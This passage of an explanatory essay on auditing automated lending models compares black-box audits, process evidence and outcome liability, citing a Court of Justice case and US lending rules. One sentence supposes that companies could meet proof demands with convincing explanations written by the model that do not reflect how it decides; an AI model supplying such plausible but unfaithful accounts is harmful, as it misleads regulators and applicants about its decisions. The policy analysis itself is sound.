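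Who has the burden of proof also matters. If a regulator has to prove that the model breaks the rule, a lender can benefit from a test too small to find anything. If the lender has to prove that its disagreement rate is below about 0.1%, it needs around 3,000 randomly chosen files without a mismatch.

The paper recommends black-box access as the minimum for auditors, partly because it protects trade secrets and personal data, and proposes a framework for deciding when they need more access. Auditors can often decide this from the hypothesis they are testing. Paired files are enough to test whether postcodes affect decisions, but an auditor who wants to show that the model checks the ratio before the missed payments needs other evidence.

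### Process evidence or liability for outcomes?

One argument for requiring process evidence is that people can't challenge a decision without knowing why a company made it. The Court of Justice relied on this in CK's case, since the GDPR gives her a right to contest automated decisions. The CFPB's 2023 circular says accurate reasons also help applicants correct mistakes and help reveal discrimination. Aggregate tests aren't enough for these purposes, because a lender could pass all of them and still give a thousand applicants false reasons.

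The opposing view is that regulators should test outcomes and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Outcome tests work on any model, and the company can keep its weights secret. Liability also gives the company a reason to investigate its model in whatever way works best. If a law required proof of an implementation claim that nobody can yet prove for a large model, companies might respond with convincing explanations written by the model, which would be worse than admitting that they don't know whether the claim is true.

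Liability works poorly when each loss is small or hard to detect. Few people would go to court over a contract for €10 a month, as CK did, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the 2019 Austrian decision in her favour. Liability also depends on laws that cover the outcome in question. One of the July 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever the lender intended. A US applicant who suspects that a postcode rule harms her ethnic group can no longer rely on unequal results alone under that regulation, so she is more likely to need evidence of how the lender made its decisions.

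It is reasonable to require process evidence for the loan rule because the bank can easily supply it by putting the rule in code. For judgements that nobody can write down as rules, such as whether a business plan is credible, outcome tests and liability are more realistic. But they are a poor substitute for a safety case before a dangerous training run, because compensation comes only after the harm and the company may be unable to pay it.
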